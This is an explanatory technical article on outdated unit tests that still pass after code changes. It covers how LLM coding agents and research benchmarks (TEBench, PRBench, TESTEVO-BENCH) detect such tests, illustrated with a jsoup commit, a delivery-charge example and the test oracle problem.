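# Outdated tests that still pass: how well LLM coding agents find them without a failing run

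## How tests fall behind the code they check

Software projects contain production code, which users run, and test code, which runs the production code and checks the results. A unit test is a short function that calls one small part of the program with a known input and compares the result with the one the test's author expected. The statement that makes this comparison is called an assertion. If the two values differ, the test fails; otherwise it passes. A project's tests together form its test suite, which developers rerun after each change.

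How much a test checks depends on its assertions. *TESTEVO-BENCH* (Wang, Wang and Nie, 2026), a collection of real code changes and their accompanying tests, includes an example from the Java library jCasbin. One test asserts that the function `hasEval()` returns true for "eval(test)" and false for "evaltest". A neighbouring test, `testReplaceEval()`, has no assertions. It logs a result and passes as long as nothing crashes, so someone has to read the log to check the result. Researchers use the term test oracle for whatever decides whether a program's behaviour is right, which may be an assertion, a written specification or a person.

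Developers save their edits as commits, each a set of changes with a message describing them. On a shared project, they usually propose one or more commits in a pull request, which colleagues review before anyone merges it into the main version of the program.

Tests have to change along with production code because, as Wang and colleagues put it, they "encode expectations about software behavior", and those expectations change. In jCasbin, developers changed one word in `hasEval()`, replacing Java's `matches()`, which requires the whole text to fit a pattern, with `find()`, which accepts a fit anywhere in the text. The method now accepted longer expressions that contained an eval call, and the developers added a test of `hasEval()` to check this. In another project, bxbot, developers added a date and time to the text that describes a bot's status. An existing test of that text failed until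 they added the new field to the test.

In *On How Developers Test Open Source Software Systems*, Zaidman, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2007) gave two reasons for keeping tests in step with the code they check. New functions need tests soon after they are added, and after a restructuring, developers have to check that the program still behaves as before. The researchers also called this upkeep a serious burden and cited an estimate that testing takes half of all the time spent on a project.

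### What a coding agent learns by running code

A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop, using tools to read a repository (the project's files and their history), edit files and run commands. According to Anthropic's documentation for its agent Claude Code, the model evaluates the request, calls tools, receives the results and repeats until the task is complete. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides the work into gathering context, taking action and verifying results, with running the tests as its example of verification. OpenAI's Codex CLI, described in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), is another such agent.

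Execution feedback is everything an agent learns by compiling and running code, including passes, failures, error messages and reports of coverage (the share of the production code that the tests execute). Failures are the most useful part because their messages typically identify the test and the line, and often show the expected and actual values, so the agent knows where to look and has a good idea of what to change.

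The survey *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025) describes how one tool, ReAccept, updates outdated tests. ReAccept compiles the model's revised test, runs it, and checks whether it reaches the changed production code. If any check fails, ReAccept returns the result to the model for another attempt, until the test passes them all or the attempts run out. ReAccept is given the old test and the code change, but an agent working on a whole repository has to find the test first, possibly among hundreds of files.

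### One commit and its three effects

jsoup is a Java library for working with HTML, the language of web pages. One of its functions, pretty-printing, lays HTML out with line breaks and indents so that people can read it. HTML has block elements, such as paragraphs, and inline elements, such as links, which run along inside a line of text. When a link is the first thing in a block, jsoup's rule is to start a new, indented line for it.

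In jsoup, the method `isInlineable()` in `Element.java` determines whether an element may stay on the current line. In an older release, it used a single condition with five parts: the element had to be of an inline kind, it could not be of a kind that is always empty, it had to be directly inside a block, outline mode had to be off, and something had to come before the element in the block. The last part, `previousSibling() != null`, caused a bug. A space before a link is a blank text node, which was enough to satisfy this check, so the link was not treated as the first thing in its block and stayed on the line. The release notes for version 1.16.1 (jsoup, 2023) list a fix for this bug, in which the first inline element in a block was not indented if a blank text node came before it.

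*Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the commit with this fix as its main example. The developer changed 12 lines of production code so that a blank text node no longer keeps the element after it from counting as first. Five test methods in three files then needed work.

Three of the tests failed. For instance, `nestedAnchorElements01()` compares jsoup's output with a fixed HTML string in which certain links share a line with the content around them. The new code put those links on their own indented lines, so the two strings no longer matched, and the developer corrected the expected one. These are breaking tests, meaning existing tests that fail or no longer compile after a change to production code. Compile failures are common when a developer renames a function or adds an argument to it, because every test that calls it the old way stops compiling.

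The test `unwrap()` passed. It also compares HTML output with an expected string, but it first strips the newlines from the output with a helper, `TextUtil.stripNewlines()`. The new rule affects only the layout, so the text that reached the assertion stayed the same even though jsoup's output changed. The developer still rewrote the test to compare the formatted output directly.

The old `unwrap()` test is a typical stale test, meaning an existing test that still passes after a change but no longer checks the intended behaviour. A test run doesn't show what behaviour was intended, so Shang and colleagues count a test as stale if it passes on the new production code and the developer updated it in the same commit to fit the revised behaviour. This rule relies on the developer's edit as evidence, so it is debatable whether the old `unwrap()` test was truly outdated. Earlier research grouped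 breaking and stale tests together as obsolete tests, which hides the fact that stale tests give no signal to an agent that works from failures.

The developer added the fifth method, `inlineInBlockShouldIndent()`, in the commit to check that an inline element gets a consistent indent after ordinary text, after a newline and after a blank space. Before the commit it was a missing test, meaning a test that new behaviour needs but nobody has written. The test of `hasEval()` in jCasbin was another. Wang and colleagues check that a new test concerns the change by requiring it to pass on the new code and fail on the old. The old `unwrap()` test passes on both, so its result doesn't show whether the code has the fix.

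Shang and colleagues also gave this commit to coding agents, with the production code changed but the tests not yet updated. They told the agents in the prompt that tests might be outdated and that passing alone was not enough. They followed Codex CLI's run in detail. The agent read the code change, searched for tests with related keywords and ran one test file, `ElementTest`. One test failed, and the agent corrected that test's expected output. It then wrote a new test for one of the developer's three cases, got the assertion wrong, and fixed it after another run. It found the other two failures, which were in a different package, only when it ran the full suite. After it fixed those, every test passed, coverage was adequate, and the agent stopped.

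Codex CLI did not update the `unwrap()` test, which never failed. Claude Code and the open-source agent OpenCode did not update it either, though both repaired all three failing tests. Codex CLI did not work out from the code which other tests the code change might affect, and found them only when they failed. Shang and colleagues call this way of working an "execute-fail-fix" loop.

A stale test left in the suite can miss a later bug. If a later edit brought the indentation bug back, the old `unwrap()` would pass again, and a project with no better test of the layout would ship the bug to users. Meanwhile, people take the passing run as a sign that the suite still checks the requirement. Agents act on it too. In the example in Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, Claude edits the code, runs the tests and "hands back something it believes works".

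### How researchers measure tests and the search for outdated ones

Two common measures of how thoroughly a suite tests a program are line coverage and branch coverage, the shares of lines and branches that the tests run. If a method has 20 lines and the tests run 15 of them, its line coverage is 75%. A branch is one possible outcome of a decision in the code, so a suite in which an `if` condition is always true covers one of its two branches, or 50%. A line counts as covered once it has run, even if no assertion depends on the result. The old `unwrap()`, for example, ran the corrected `isInlineable()` but discarded the part of the output that the correction had changed.

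Mutation testing checks whether tests fail when the code is wrong. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small deliberate fault, such as a `!=` changed to `==`. A test kills a mutant by failing on it. If the tool makes 50 mutants and the tests kill 30, the mutation score is 60%. A mutant that only put jsoup's line breaks in the wrong places would survive tests that use the old `unwrap()`, because it removes newlines before the comparison. Both measures can cover a whole program or only the code that matters to one change. Wang and colleagues restrict them to the production code that the tests in question depend on.

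Precision and recall measure how well an agent, or any other tool, finds outdated tests. Precision is the share of flagged tests that are outdated, and recall is the share of outdated tests that the tool flags. Shang and colleagues count a test method as flagged if the agent modifies or deletes it, and the flag as correct if the developer did so too. They are more lenient about missing tests, accepting any new test in a file where the developer also added one.

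The jsoup commit will do for the arithmetic, with the missing test left aside. It had four outdated tests, three breaking and one stale. Suppose that an agent edits five tests, the three breaking ones and two that needed no change. Three of its five flags are right, so its precision is 60%, and it has found three of the four outdated tests, so its recall is 75%. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

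F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / 1.35 here, or about 67%. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two figures, so a tool cannot get a high F1 by flagging every test in the project. That would raise recall to 100% but reduce precision to almost zero.

An overall score like this can hide a complete failure on stale tests. The agent in the example found three of the four outdated tests, but the one it missed was the commit's only stale test, so its recall on stale tests was zero. When Shang and colleagues scored the types separately over 314 commits, the average F1 was about 60% for breaking tests and 36% for stale ones.

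## Why a passing run says little about whether a test is outdated

A change in production code can make a test fail only if several things happen in sequence inside the program. If any of them doesn't happen, the test passes.

An online shop charges 5 for delivery. Orders above 50 used to ship free, as did all orders from members. The shop then decided that an order of exactly 50 should ship free too, and a developer changed `>` to `>=`:

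```python
def delivery_charge(total, member):
    large = total >= 50      # before the change: total > 50
    if large or member:
        return 0
    return 5
```

The existing test places two non-member orders, one of 80 and one of 20, and asserts that delivery costs 0 for the first and 5 for the second. Both assertions are true under either rule, so the test passes on both versions of the code.

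### The chain from execution to assertion

Researchers use the RIPR model (reachability, infection, propagation and revealability) to describe how tests detect faults. According to *Goal-Oriented Mutation Testing with Focal Methods* (2018), a test must reach the faulty statement, the fault must make the program's state (the current values of its variables) wrong, the error must propagate to the output, and the test must assert on it there. The same conditions apply to an intended change, with "different from before" in place of "wrong". An existing test fails if all four conditions hold, which makes it a breaking test, and passes if any is missing.

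In the shop, a test for printing addresses never calls `delivery_charge()`, so the change can't affect it. The test with orders of 80 and 20 runs the changed line, but `large` is true for 80 and false for 20 with either operator, so the program's state is the same as before the change. These two orders cover every line of the function and both outcomes of its `if`, so a coverage report shows no gaps.

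Only a total of exactly 50 gives `large` a different value. If a test places such an order for a member, `large` is now true instead of false, but the function still returns 0 because members get free delivery anyway. *Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark* (2018) uses the term "strong" coincidental correctness for the similar case where a fault alters the program's state but the test still passes. Differences that are lost before reaching the output seem to be common. *Suggestions on Test Suite Improvements with Automatic Infection and Propagation Analysis* (2019) cites work by Lin and colleagues, who concluded that such differences are the main reason tests miss mutants.

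If a non-member places the order of 50, the difference does reach the output, and the charge falls from 5 to 0. A test that asserts only that the charge is never negative will still pass. *Property-Based Mutation Testing* (2023) notes that an oracle misses a failure when it doesn't check the part of the output that contains the wrong value. jsoup's old `unwrap()` test missed the change at this last step because it removed the newlines before its assertion.

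Randomly chosen orders would probably not include the one total that the change affects. *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, by Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues, shows that if a bug affects a share ε of all inputs, the probability that k randomly chosen tests all miss it is (1 − ε)^k. Suppose order totals run from 0.01 to 100.00 and are all equally likely. The change affects one total in 10,000, so 1,000 random orders would miss it about 90% of the time. The paper uses the formula to illustrate what sampling can miss, but programmers often choose boundary values on purpose. A programmer who had done so under the old rule would have written a test in which an order of 50 pays 5. That test would have failed after the change and been easy to find, so tests with less carefully chosen inputs are more likely to go stale while still passing.

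A test can also miss a change when its assertion takes the expected value from the code it is testing. If the shop's code keeps the threshold in a constant, `FREE_FROM`, and a test asserts that an order of `FREE_FROM` ships free, the test passes whatever number a developer puts there. Canedo (2026), in *Oracles That Cannot Fail*, studied this problem in an air traffic control simulator, in which waiting aircraft fly a racetrack-shaped loop. One mutant lowered an aircraft's speed from 230 to 200 knots, which made its turns 24% tighter. A test of the loop's width allowed a deviation of only 6% but still passed, because it calculated the expected width with the same turn-radius function and the same wrong speed.

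When Canedo based the expected width on the published flying procedure, the tests killed 8 more of the 46 mutants. In the opposite experiment, changing a sound test to take its expected value from the code lost 4 of 19. These figures come from one simulator, which Canedo wrote along with its tests. Taking expected values from the code is convenient because nobody has to edit the `FREE_FROM` test when the threshold moves, but a pass then doesn't show which threshold the shop wants.

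### Old and new tests on old and new code

After a change, there are two versions of the code and, once someone edits the tests, two versions of the tests, so there are four possible runs. The table includes a second existing test and a second new one because tests of the same kind can give different results.

| Test | Old code (free above 50) | New code (free from 50) | What the results prove | What they leave open |
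|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing test: 80 ships free, 20 pays 5 | passes | passes | The assertions are true under both rules | Whether anyone should update the test |
| Another existing test: 50 pays 5 | passes | fails | The change reaches this assertion | Whether the test or the code is wrong |
| New test: 50 ships free | fails | passes | The result depends on the change | Whether the shop wanted this change |
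| Another new test: 90 ships free | passes | passes | The assertion is true under both rules | Whether any other test checks the change |

The best result available is a new test that fails on the old code and passes on the new, but even that doesn't prove the new code is correct. If the developer had mistakenly typed 45 instead of 50, an order of 50 would ship free, orders of 80 and 20 would behave as before, and every test in the table that passes on the new code would also pass on the mistaken code.

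A test that passes on both the old and the new code is harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues use the four runs to sort their tests, and they discard new tests that pass on both as "redundant". They also discard edits to existing tests whose old version still passes on the new code. They call these tests "refined" and exclude them because people refine tests for reasons that range from typos to better coverage. (The paper prints "old code" in its description of this filter, but its update tasks all need an old test that passes on the old code, so the filter makes sense only if it means the new code.) Shang and colleagues keep many tests with this same pattern and label them stale, and the runs alone don't show which treatment is right.

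### What a pass does to the odds

Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how much a result should change an estimate. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't:

posterior odds of staleness = prior odds × P(pass | stale) / P(pass | not stale)

The prior odds are the odds that a test is stale before the run, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. P(pass | stale), the probability that a stale test passes, is 1 by definition. P(pass | not stale), the probability that any other test passes, is usually close to 1 as well, because most tests in a project have nothing to do with a given change. The fraction is therefore about 1, so a pass hardly changes the odds.

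If a project has 1,000 tests and a change makes three of them breaking and one stale, the odds that a randomly chosen test is stale are 1 to 999 before the run. The stale test passes, and so do 996 of the other 999, so a pass multiplies the odds by 1 / (996/999), or about 1.003, which makes them 1 to 996. The pass makes staleness very slightly more likely because a failure would have ruled it out. A second run adds no information if the tests give the same result each time.

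A pass is some evidence that a test isn't outdated if outdated tests include breaking ones. Four of the 1,000 tests were outdated, but only one of the 997 that passed was, so a pass lowers the risk from 0.4% to 0.1%. All of that reduction comes from excluding the three tests that failed. If the change had produced four stale tests and no breaking ones, all 1,000 would have passed and the risk would have stayed at 0.4%.

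A pass is stronger evidence of staleness when somebody expected the test to fail. Suppose a developer reads the change and picks out ten tests that it should affect. Eight break, one is stale but still passes, and one passes and needed no edit. The prior odds of staleness in this group are 1 to 9. The stale test passes, but only one of the other nine does, so a pass multiplies the odds by 1 / (1/9), or 9, which makes them even. The probability of staleness rises from 10% to 50%, which gives the developer a good reason to read both tests that passed.

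An agent could look for outdated tests that still pass by predicting which tests will fail before it runs them, then reading the ones that pass unexpectedly. Codex CLI did nothing like this on the jsoup commit. Predicting the failures is the difficult part, because the agent has to know how the change was supposed to affect each test.

### Three situations in which an outdated test passes

The test with orders of 80 and 20 passes because its assertions hold under both rules. This is the easiest case to handle, since the two versions of the code differ only for orders of 50, and comparing them shows which order the test is missing. Whether the test is outdated is less clear, because everything it asserts is still true. If the developer adds an order of 50 to it, the old version counts as stale under Shang and colleagues' rule. If the developer leaves it alone and writes a separate test, the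 same gap counts as a missing test.

Other tests check an old option that still works but that people are no longer meant to use. Suppose that the shop once gave free delivery to customers who typed the code FREEPOST at the checkout, and has since replaced the code with membership. The developers left the code working because old emails still advertise it. A test that types FREEPOST and expects free delivery will pass, because this part of the program behaves as it always did and there is no change for the assertion to detect. The test describes the program correctly, but it covers a route that the shop has abandoned, and perhaps no test covers the new one. If the shop has promised to honour the old codes, however, the test is still needed. Whether it is outdated therefore depends on whether the shop made that promise, which a test run can't show.

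The hardest case is when the requirement has changed but the code and the tests still match each other. Suppose the shop raises its threshold for free delivery from 50 to 60 and nobody tells the developers. The code still has `total >= 50`. The tests check that an order of 49 pays 5 for delivery and that an order of 50 ships free, and both pass. If all prices are whole numbers, these tests also kill the mutants at the boundary. The test at 50 fails if `>=` becomes `>` or the threshold becomes 51, because the order is then charged for delivery. The test at 49 fails if the threshold becomes 49, because that order then ships free. Yet the test at 50 is outdated, because an order of 50 should now pay for delivery.

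Better testing doesn't help here, because a mutation tool makes its mutants from the current code, where 50 is assumed to be correct. A mathematical proof wouldn't help either. Amrollahi and colleagues, who argue for replacing tests with proofs, say that a proof has no sampling error "with respect to the stated formal specification". A proof that the code ships orders free from 50 upwards would still be valid after the shop chose 60.

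Once someone changes the code to 60, the test, still at 50, fails and becomes an ordinary breaking test. Until then, an agent has no code change to examine. Shang and colleagues' benchmark can't cover this situation because it includes only commits that change both production code and tests.

### The test oracle problem

All of this lacks an independent source for the right answer. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, surveys 694 publications on the subject from 1978, when the term "test oracle" first appeared, to 2012. It defines the test oracle problem as the challenge of distinguishing a system's desired behaviour for a given input from behaviour that may be incorrect. Deciding what the output should be is harder to automate than generating inputs, and a person has to do it when no specification or other automatic check is adequate.

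They define an oracle D as a partial function that takes a record of inputs and observed outputs and returns true or false, but gives no verdict on some records. They also define a ground truth G, an imaginary oracle that gives the correct verdict on every record, which they say nobody can know except in trivial cases. D is sound if G accepts everything that D accepts.

These definitions separate two of the shop's tests. The test with orders of 80 and 20 agrees with G on both orders and has no verdict on an order of 50. After the requirement moves to 60, the test at 50 accepts free delivery where G rejects it, so it is unsound. A developer can repair the first test by adding to it, but repairing the second requires someone to overrule its existing verdict.

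Barr and colleagues also explain what happens to an oracle between version i of a program and version i + 1. Regression testing, the practice of rerunning old tests after a change, assumes that the previous version can serve as the oracle for whatever already worked. For a bug fix, this is reasonable, because the desired behaviour hasn't changed and Dᵢ₊₁ = Dᵢ. For a new feature, developers keep the old oracle and add verdicts on the new behaviour, ΔD, so that Dᵢ₊₁ = Dᵢ ∪ ΔD. Changed requirements are different, because for at least one behaviour α the verdicts conflict:

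Dᵢ₊₁(α) ≠ Dᵢ(α)

A simple union no longer works, so ΔD has to replace the old verdict wherever the two conflict. Earlier researchers had grouped new features and changed requirements together as "perfective" maintenance, but Barr and colleagues separated them because they affect oracles so differently. In the shop's first change, α is an order of 50 that pays 5, which the old rule accepts and the new one rejects. The two oracles agree on orders of 80 and 20, so a test that uses only those orders keeps passing.

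The formula assumes that ΔD, the behaviour that should have changed, is already known. Comparing the two versions of the code shows only the behaviour that did change. Suppose two shops have identical code and tests, all with a threshold of 50, but one shop wants 50 and the other has decided on 60. A tool that reads only code, tests and test results gets the same input from both shops, so it must return the same answer, which will be wrong for one of them. Even a more capable model would need further evidence of intent, such as a commit message, a written requirement, a behavioural contract or a reply from the shop's owner.

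Such evidence has faults too. Barr and colleagues write that specifications "rapidly fall out of date when they exist at all", and that ordinary documentation is often partial and ambiguous. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* concludes that oracles are heuristics that help with decisions but sometimes lead to the wrong one. A commit gives some evidence of what the code should do, because its author usually meant to do roughly what the change does. That helps with the FREEPOST test and the missing order of 50, but not when a requirement changed without a commit.

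### Vacuous passes and rotten green tests

Hardware verification engineers have long dealt with checks that pass for the wrong reason. In model checking, a program proves that a design meets a written specification on every possible input. In *Vacuity in Testing*, Ball and Kupferman give the example "every request is eventually followed by a grant". A design in which nobody ever sends a request satisfies this specification, so the check passes without examining any grants. Engineers call this a vacuous pass. Ball and Kupferman quote an earlier report by Beer and colleagues that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that these passes always pointed to a real problem.

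Ball and Kupferman applied the idea to testing. A test suite passes a specification vacuously if it would also pass a more demanding one. Suppose the shop's specification includes the line "an order of exactly 50 ships free". The orders of 80 and 20 satisfy this line, but they would also satisfy "an order of exactly 50 costs 1,000 to deliver". A vacuity check would flag this, and somebody could add an order of 50. But the check works only if the specification contains the new rule. If it still says only that orders above 50 ship free and all others pay, then 80 and 20 exercise both halves of the rule and the check finds nothing wrong. The check would also miss a test like the one of the aircraft's loop, which Canedo notes is not vacuous under any published definition, because its comparison depends on both values.

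Ordinary test suites have a related defect, the rotten green test, which passes but contains an assertion that never runs. *Rotten Green Tests* (Delplanque, Ducasse and colleagues, 2019) named the defect and found 294 cases among 19,905 tests in mature projects written in the language Pharo. Some had gone unnoticed for at least five years. *RTj* (Martinez, Etien and colleagues, 2019) found 427 rotten tests in 26 of 67 popular Java projects. One, from Alibaba's library Sentinel, loops over a list and makes an assertion about each item, but the list is always empty. In 253 of the 427, the assertion was in a conditional branch that the test didn't take. *Rotten green tests in Java, Pharo and Python* (Aranega, Delplanque and colleagues, 2021) found bugs in Pharo and Python code that rotten tests had hidden.

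Rotten tests are much easier to find than stale ones. Martinez and colleagues' tool lists the assertions in each test, runs the tests and records which lines execute. It raises some false alarms, for instance when a test has one set of assertions for Java 9 and another for other versions, but it needs no information about what the program is for. The tool usually misses stale tests because their assertions run, as the one in `unwrap()` did every time, and are true.

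A test can become stale and rotten at the same time. If a change makes a function return an empty list, a test whose assertions are inside a loop over that list still passes but checks nothing. An agent could find such a test without a failure or any statement of intent by comparing which assertions ran before and after the change.

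## What commit histories show about outdated tests

To measure how well a tool finds outdated tests, researchers need thousands of examples with known answers. Most take the answers from commit histories. They count the old version of a test as outdated if a developer changed it along with the production code, and as fine if the developer changed only the production code. This method takes little effort and doesn't depend on a failing run, so it can find outdated tests that still pass as well as those that break. But it assumes that every edit was necessary and that every test left alone needed no edit.

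### Labels from developers' edits

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Facilitating the Co-Evolution of Production and Test Code*, applied the idea to all 975 Java projects of the Apache Software Foundation. They paired tests with production code by name, since the tests for a Java class `HexDump` conventionally go in a class called `HexDumpTest`. If a test class changed within 48 hours of its production class, they labelled the pair positive, meaning that the test needed an update. If it hadn't changed after 480 hours (20 days), they labelled the pair negative. They collected 210,291 positive pairs and 217,831 negative ones.

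SITAR is a machine-learning tool that uses features of a code change, such as altered return values, to predict whether the paired test should change too. When trained and tested on commits from the same project, it averaged 81.4% precision and 76.1% recall across 20 projects.

The paper's opening example shows how arbitrary the time limits are. On June 13, 2011, a developer of Apache's commons-pool changed `setFactory()` so that it throws an error if the pool already has a factory. One test set the factory twice. It wasn't updated until June 16, with 17 commits in between, and running it during those three days would have caused an error. The test was plainly outdated, but the update came too late for the 48-hour rule to label it positive, and the 20-day rule doesn't label it negative either.

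Sun, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Identification of the Co-Evolution of Production and Test Code*, checked how often the edit to a test was related to the edit to the code. They collected 33,567 pairs of changes from 44 well-tested Java projects. In each pair, a test class changed in the same commit as its production class or later. Three volunteers with five years of Java experience read a random 380 of these pairs and decided whether the production change had prompted the test change.

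When both changes were in one commit, 172 of the 194 pairs were genuine, an error rate of 11%. The labels got worse quickly as the gap between the changes grew. Only 11 of 24 pairs were genuine when the test changed up to 12 hours later, and only 4 of 111 when it changed more than 20 days later. Over the whole sample, 187 of the 380 pairs (49%) were false. The noise in such a dataset therefore depends heavily on how long a gap its makers allow, and the same-commit rule gives the cleanest labels.

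In most of the unrelated edits, developers tidied the test code, moved it to a new version of the test framework, or silenced style-checker warnings. In one commit to the project easy-rules, a developer changed "evaluate" to "execute" in a log message and, separately, rewrote how the test class prints its output. Of the 22 false pairs from single commits, 10 involved changes to variable modifiers, such as adding Java's `final`, which stops code from reassigning a variable.

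But in 29 of the 187 false pairs, developers edited the test because of a change to a different production class from the one with the matching name. In Joda-Time, for example, developers fixed a bug in `Days.daysBetween` by editing the class `BaseSingleFieldPeriod`, and added cases to `TestDays`. Anyone searching a whole project for tests that need attention would want to find `TestDays`, so for that purpose the error rate is closer to 42% than 49%.

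Sun and colleagues used their findings to build CHOSEN, which cleans up the labels. It starts with a 12-hour limit and then applies five corrections. One rejects a pair if its two edits share no words, and another rejects a pair if the test edit only restructures the code. On a second set of 380 pairs labelled by hand, CHOSEN had an F1 of 92.8%.

Sun and colleagues also rebuilt SITAR and relabelled by hand 741 of its test pairs from jsoup, Log4j2 and Flink. On jsoup, SITAR's precision was 52% with the original labels and 39% with the new ones. Across the three projects, its precision on the hand labels ranged from 39% to 73% and its recall from 50% to 67%, mostly well below the published averages. Part of the gap comes from noisy labels and part from how the data was split. Sun and colleagues trained the tool on older commits and tested it on newer ones, whereas the original study split its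 data at random, which can let information about the test cases leak into the training data.

Later tools work with single methods. *Fix the Tests* (2024) describes CEPROT as the first transformer-based tool to both identify and update outdated tests of this kind. In CEPROT's data, a test is labeled outdated if it changed in the same commit as a production method it covers. *Automated Test Case Repair Using Language Models* (2024) reports 30 invalid or unusable examples in CEPROT's evaluation set, including 12 in which the old and new tests were identical. That paper labels its own data by running the tests before and after the repair.

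Labels based on edits are still in use. *Predictive Test Optimization Without Historical Failure Data* (2026) proposes them for training models that choose which tests to run. One advantage is that these labels involve no test runs, so flaky tests, which pass or fail unpredictably, can't corrupt them. The paper includes a manual check of 50 commits per project for accidental matches.

### Three counts of outdated tests that pass

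Three datasets from 2026 combine edits with test runs, so researchers can separate outdated tests that passed from those that broke. The datasets' results look very different.

| Dataset | What it counts | Which passing tests it includes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEBench | Commits | Tests that the developer edited in the same commit | 207 of 314 commits (66%) have at least one |
| PRBench | Outdated tests | Tests that lost coverage or mutation score | 15 of 571 tests (3%) |
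| TESTEVO-BENCH replication | Edited tests | Tests that the developer edited in the same commit | 231 of 1,369 tests (17%) |

TEBench, the benchmark by Shang and colleagues that includes the jsoup commit, has 314 commits. In 207 of them, the developer edited at least one test that still passed on the new production code. In 138 of those, no existing test broke, so an agent that ran the suite would have had no failure to start from.

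Tian, Liu and colleagues (*MuMuTestUp*, 2026) built PRBench from pull requests that changed test code in 10 Java projects. They required the old tests to run successfully on the old code and the new tests to run successfully on the new code. They counted an old test as outdated if, when run on the new code, it didn't compile, failed, or passed with lower coverage or a lower mutation score for the production method it targets. Of the 571 outdated tests, 401 didn't compile and 155 failed. Only 15 passed, 9 with lower coverage and 6 with a lower mutation score.

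This rule excludes most of the stale tests described so far. When the online shop changed `>` to `>=`, the test with orders of 80 and 20 still ran every line and could still detect the same kinds of mutants, so neither its coverage nor its mutation score would fall. The old `unwrap()` test would probably not qualify either because, judging by its name, it targets jsoup's own `unwrap()` method, and the commit changed a different one. The 3% figure shows that tests rarely lose coverage or mutation score while still passing, but tests can go stale in other ways.

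In *TESTEVO-BENCH*, Wang and colleagues repeated CEPROT's labelling on 105 repositories and then ran the tests. They found 1,369 test methods that had changed with production code. Of the old versions, 1,138 failed or didn't compile on the new code. The runs didn't confirm the other 231 as broken, and Wang and colleagues call most of them refinements, such as stronger assertions and optional coverage improvements.

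jsoup's developer wrote a stronger assertion for `unwrap()`. TEBench therefore classifies the old test as stale, while TESTEVO-BENCH classifies the edit as a refinement and PRBench probably excludes the test.

The units matter as much as the definitions. Suppose that 17% of edited tests had still been passing, as in the replication, and that every commit edited four tests. If the passing ones were spread at random, the share of commits with at least one would be

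1 − (1 − 0.17)⁴ ≈ 53%

Rates of 17% per test and 66% per commit could therefore come from fairly similar projects. In reality, such edits probably cluster in certain commits, which would make the share lower than 53%.

It would be a mistake to average the three figures or to quote any of them as the share of tests that go stale. Measuring that share would require identifying every test that a code change made outdated, including those nobody edited, but all three datasets start from changes that developers made to their tests.

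### Whether an edited test was outdated

A developer's edit to a test shows that they preferred the new version, but not that anything was wrong with the old one. jsoup's `unwrap()` method removes an element from a page and keeps its contents, and a test of that has no obvious need to check line breaks. Programmers often strip newlines before a comparison so that a test won't fail every time the layout changes. Whoever wrote the old test may have ignored formatting on purpose, in which case the test worked as intended both before and after the commit. The suite didn't need this test to cover the new rule either, since the same commit corrected three layout tests and added a fourth.

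On the other hand, the developer knew the project, was working on layout at the time, and chose to make this test check layout too. That choice is good evidence of what the developer wanted from the test from then on, but weaker evidence that the old version was a defect an agent should have found.

Shang and colleagues reply that developers' edits are "a faithful record of actual developer intent", though perhaps not the only correct solution. They score updates on several measures, including whether the tests run and what they cover, so that an agent doesn't lose too many points for writing a good test that differs from the developer's. Their reply addresses how an agent updates a test, but not whether the test needed updating.

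To screen out pointless edits, they discard commits whose test changes affect neither test results nor coverage. These made up about half of the roughly 5,600 commits they removed at that stage. But the filter applies to whole commits, so a commit that repairs one breaking test and makes a cosmetic edit to a passing one can get through, and the passing test then counts as stale. The filter can also discard real cases. The new `unwrap()` test passes, as the old one did, and runs essentially the same production code. If it had been the only test in the commit, the filter would probably have discarded the commit.

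Wang and colleagues avoid the argument by leaving refined tests out of their benchmark. Few people would dispute the resulting labels, but the benchmark's update tasks then contain no stale tests, so it can't show whether an agent would find any. Wang and colleagues conclude that "execution is necessary for accurate labels". That is reasonable for breaking tests, but stale tests still pass, so their labels need another source. Tian and colleagues use coverage and mutation scores, which they consider worth including even though the scores add few cases.

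The opposite error is harder to measure, because all of these methods count a stale test as up to date if nobody edited it. Wang, Wen and colleagues cite earlier research on why developers leave tests outdated: they lack the time to maintain them, don't know that a relevant test exists, or lack the time to run the whole suite and find the outdated ones. But a full run wouldn't reveal a stale test that still passes. Sun and colleagues' sample of 380 pairs couldn't reveal neglected tests either, because somebody had changed the test in every pair. If an agent found a stale test that the developer had missed, a benchmark based on the developer's edits would count that finding as an error.

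TEBench's labels may therefore overstate how many edited tests are stale and understate how many unedited tests are, which nobody has checked. People who know the projects would have to read a random sample of both groups to find out.

### Judging a test by reading it

Whatever their faults, these labels allow a direct trial of whether a model can recognise an outdated test without running it. Chi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *REACCEPT*, carried one out. Before ReAccept updates a test, it asks a language model, in this case a version of GPT-4, whether the test needs updating at all. The model receives the production code before and after the change, written p and p′, and the existing test t. If t′ is the test after the commit, the correct answer is

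Identify(p, p′, t) = 1 if t ≠ t′, and 0 otherwise

The formula equates a test that the developer changed with a test that had to be updated. Each test is already paired with the code that changed, so the model only has to give a yes-or-no answer.

When Chi and colleagues prompted the model without added guidance, it did poorly because it treated any change to the production code as making the related test obsolete. They suggest that the training data may have contained too many examples of code and tests changing together, or that the model may lack information about particular projects. To address this, they added written guidance drawn from past commits, for instance that a minor refactoring doesn't make a function's test outdated if the function's core behaviour stays the same.

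With this guidance, ReAccept gave the following answers on 2,231 pairs:

| | Flagged as outdated | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer changed the test | 496 | 24 | 520 |
| Developer left the test alone | 53 | 1,658 | 1,711 |

These counts give a precision of 90.3% (496/549), a recall of 95.4% (496/520) and an F1 of 92.8%. The results table in the same 2024 preprint lists 95.6%, 96.5% and 96.0%. The two sets can't both be right for the same run. The difference affects the ranking, because CEPROT's F1 in the table is 94.0%, which is below ReAccept's F1 in the table but above the F1 calculated from the counts.

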